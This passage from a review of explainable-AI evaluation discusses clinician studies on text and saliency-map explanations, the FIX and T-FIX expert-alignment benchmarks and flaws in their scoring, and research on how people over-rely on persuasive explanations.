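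Three radiologists had also rated how much of each explanation was medically correct, which doesn't measure its faithfulness. The most dangerous explanations were medically sound ones that accompanied a wrong suggestion. When these explanations were written as text, clinicians were 10.1 points more likely to accept the suggestion than when they saw no explanation.

Explanations helped when right suggestions had good explanations and wrong suggestions had poor ones. In these cases, clinicians with both text and a map were 7.1 points more accurate than those with text alone and 4.5 points more accurate than those with the map alone. (The paper gives their gain over no explanation as 4.3 points in one place and 6.3 in another.) When the explanation's quality didn't match the suggestion's correctness, which a clinician can't know in advance, the map lowered accuracy by 4.9 points compared with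 no explanation.

### Do the units match those that experts use?

Lage and colleagues' results suggest using units that readers already know. *The FIX Benchmark* (Jin, Havaldar and colleagues, 2024) scores how well a program's units match those of experts, without requiring a new user study each time. It has six datasets from medicine, psychology and astronomy. For images of gallbladder surgery, the experts' units are organs and other structures that surgeons outlined.

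The score for a proposed group of pixels $g$ is its overlap with the best-matching expert region $g^*$:

$$\text{ExpertAlign}(g) = \max_{g^*}\frac{|g \cap g^*|}{|g \cup g^*|}.$$

This is the number of pixels in both regions divided by the number in at least one, so a perfect match scores 1. Each pixel then gets the average score of the groups that contain it, or zero if no group does. The FIXScore is the average of these pixel scores.

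| Units | Gallbladder surgery | Chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image as one unit | 0.465 | 0.215 |
| Segment Anything | 0.364 | 0.315 |
| Watershed segmentation | 0.281 | 0.145 |
| Quickshift, LIME's default | 0.266 | 0.342 |
| Random groups | 0.108 | 0.043 |
| Square patches | 0.033 | 0.100 |

None of the methods scores close to 1, and on surgery images the highest-scoring "segmentation" leaves the picture undivided. This is because, under the formula, a single unit covering the whole image scores the share of the image covered by the largest expert region. In a ten-pixel image where the liver covers six pixels, the gallbladder two and the background two, the whole image scores 0.6. A program that outlines the gallbladder and the background exactly but cuts the liver in half gets 0.5 for the liver pixels, 1 for the gallbladder pixels and 0 for the background, an average of 0.5. It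 scores lower even though its units can separate the liver from the gallbladder, which a single unit can't do.

The score for politeness has a similar problem. For each group of words, it finds the category, such as gratitude or apology, that fits the group best, and averages the similarity to that category. Splitting a phrase into words can never lower the score, because each word is then compared with its own best category. Single words scored highest, with 0.685 against 0.635 for phrases and 0.611 for sentences, but the formula guarantees that words score at least as high, so the result isn't evidence that experts would rather read "not" and "good" separately.

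The expert regions for chest X-rays also came from a pretrained segmentation model, because Jin and colleagues couldn't find a dataset with both diagnoses and outlines. The overlap score doesn't depend on the model being explained, so a high score shows only that an expert would recognise the units.

*T-FIX* (Havaldar, You and colleagues, 2025) extended the idea to explanations in text. A language model splits an explanation into separate claims, gives 0 to those that the input doesn't support, and compares the rest with criteria that experts have approved, such as the higher risk of rapid sepsis in people over 65. Each claim gets 1, 0.5 or 0, and the explanation's score is the average.

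Across six language models available in January 2026 and four styles of prompt, average scores ranged from 0.66 to 0.92 for recognising emotions but only from 0.30 to 0.56 for predicting sepsis. The scores were not consistently related to the models' accuracy. A model can therefore mention what a doctor would look for and still give the wrong answer, as with the sound explanations of wrong suggestions that misled Kayser's clinicians. The criteria may also partly reflect what language models treat as plausible, because a language model wrote the first draft and the experts left about 90% of it unchanged.

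### Why people over-rely on explanations they like

*2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology* (2024) describes over-reliance as the most common error in studies of people who make decisions with AI. Explanations can make over-reliance worse. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2026), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, cites research in which people trusted predictions more readily when given an explanation, often without examining it carefully.

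People tend to like explanations that read well and fit what they expect, and an explanation can do both even when the model is wrong. The text generator in Kayser and colleagues' study was given the classifier's label and had learned its style from radiology reports, so it could produce a professional-sounding reason for a wrong label. Kayser and colleagues suggest that this assertive, human-like style led people to trust its explanations too much.

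A poor saliency map, by contrast, helped clinicians notice wrong suggestions. But an odd map can also make someone reject a correct suggestion. Dembinsky and colleagues point out that people can't tell whether an unexpected heatmap comes from a flawed model or a flawed explanation method.

Adding the saliency map to the text is the least burdensome safeguard in these studies. It prevented the 7.3-point loss on wrong suggestions and took clinicians almost no extra time, and they liked the combination almost as much as text alone. However, the texts came from a small specialised model, and a current language model may write more persuasive ones.

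In Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' third experiment, 1,000 people estimated all the apartment prices before they saw a model. Those who then saw the coefficients corrected the inflated prices about as well as those who saw a black box. The researchers think looking at each apartment first may have helped people notice the odd layouts, but they had also changed other parts of the procedure.

In their fourth experiment, with 800 people, half of the participants saw a red warning whenever an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Those participants corrected the model more than the others did, and visible coefficients no longer made a significant difference. The researchers had invented the unusual apartments, so they knew when to show the warning. A real system would have to detect such cases itself, and people might learn to ignore the warning if false alarms were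 frequent. The researchers also suggest hiding a model's coefficients until someone asks for them, but they didn't test this.

A study of whether explanations help people catch a model's errors needs enough cases in which the model is wrong. If a model errs 2% of the time, a participant who sees 100 ordinary cases will encounter about two errors, too few to show whether the explanation helps. Kayser and colleagues made sure that 30% of the model's suggestions were wrong.
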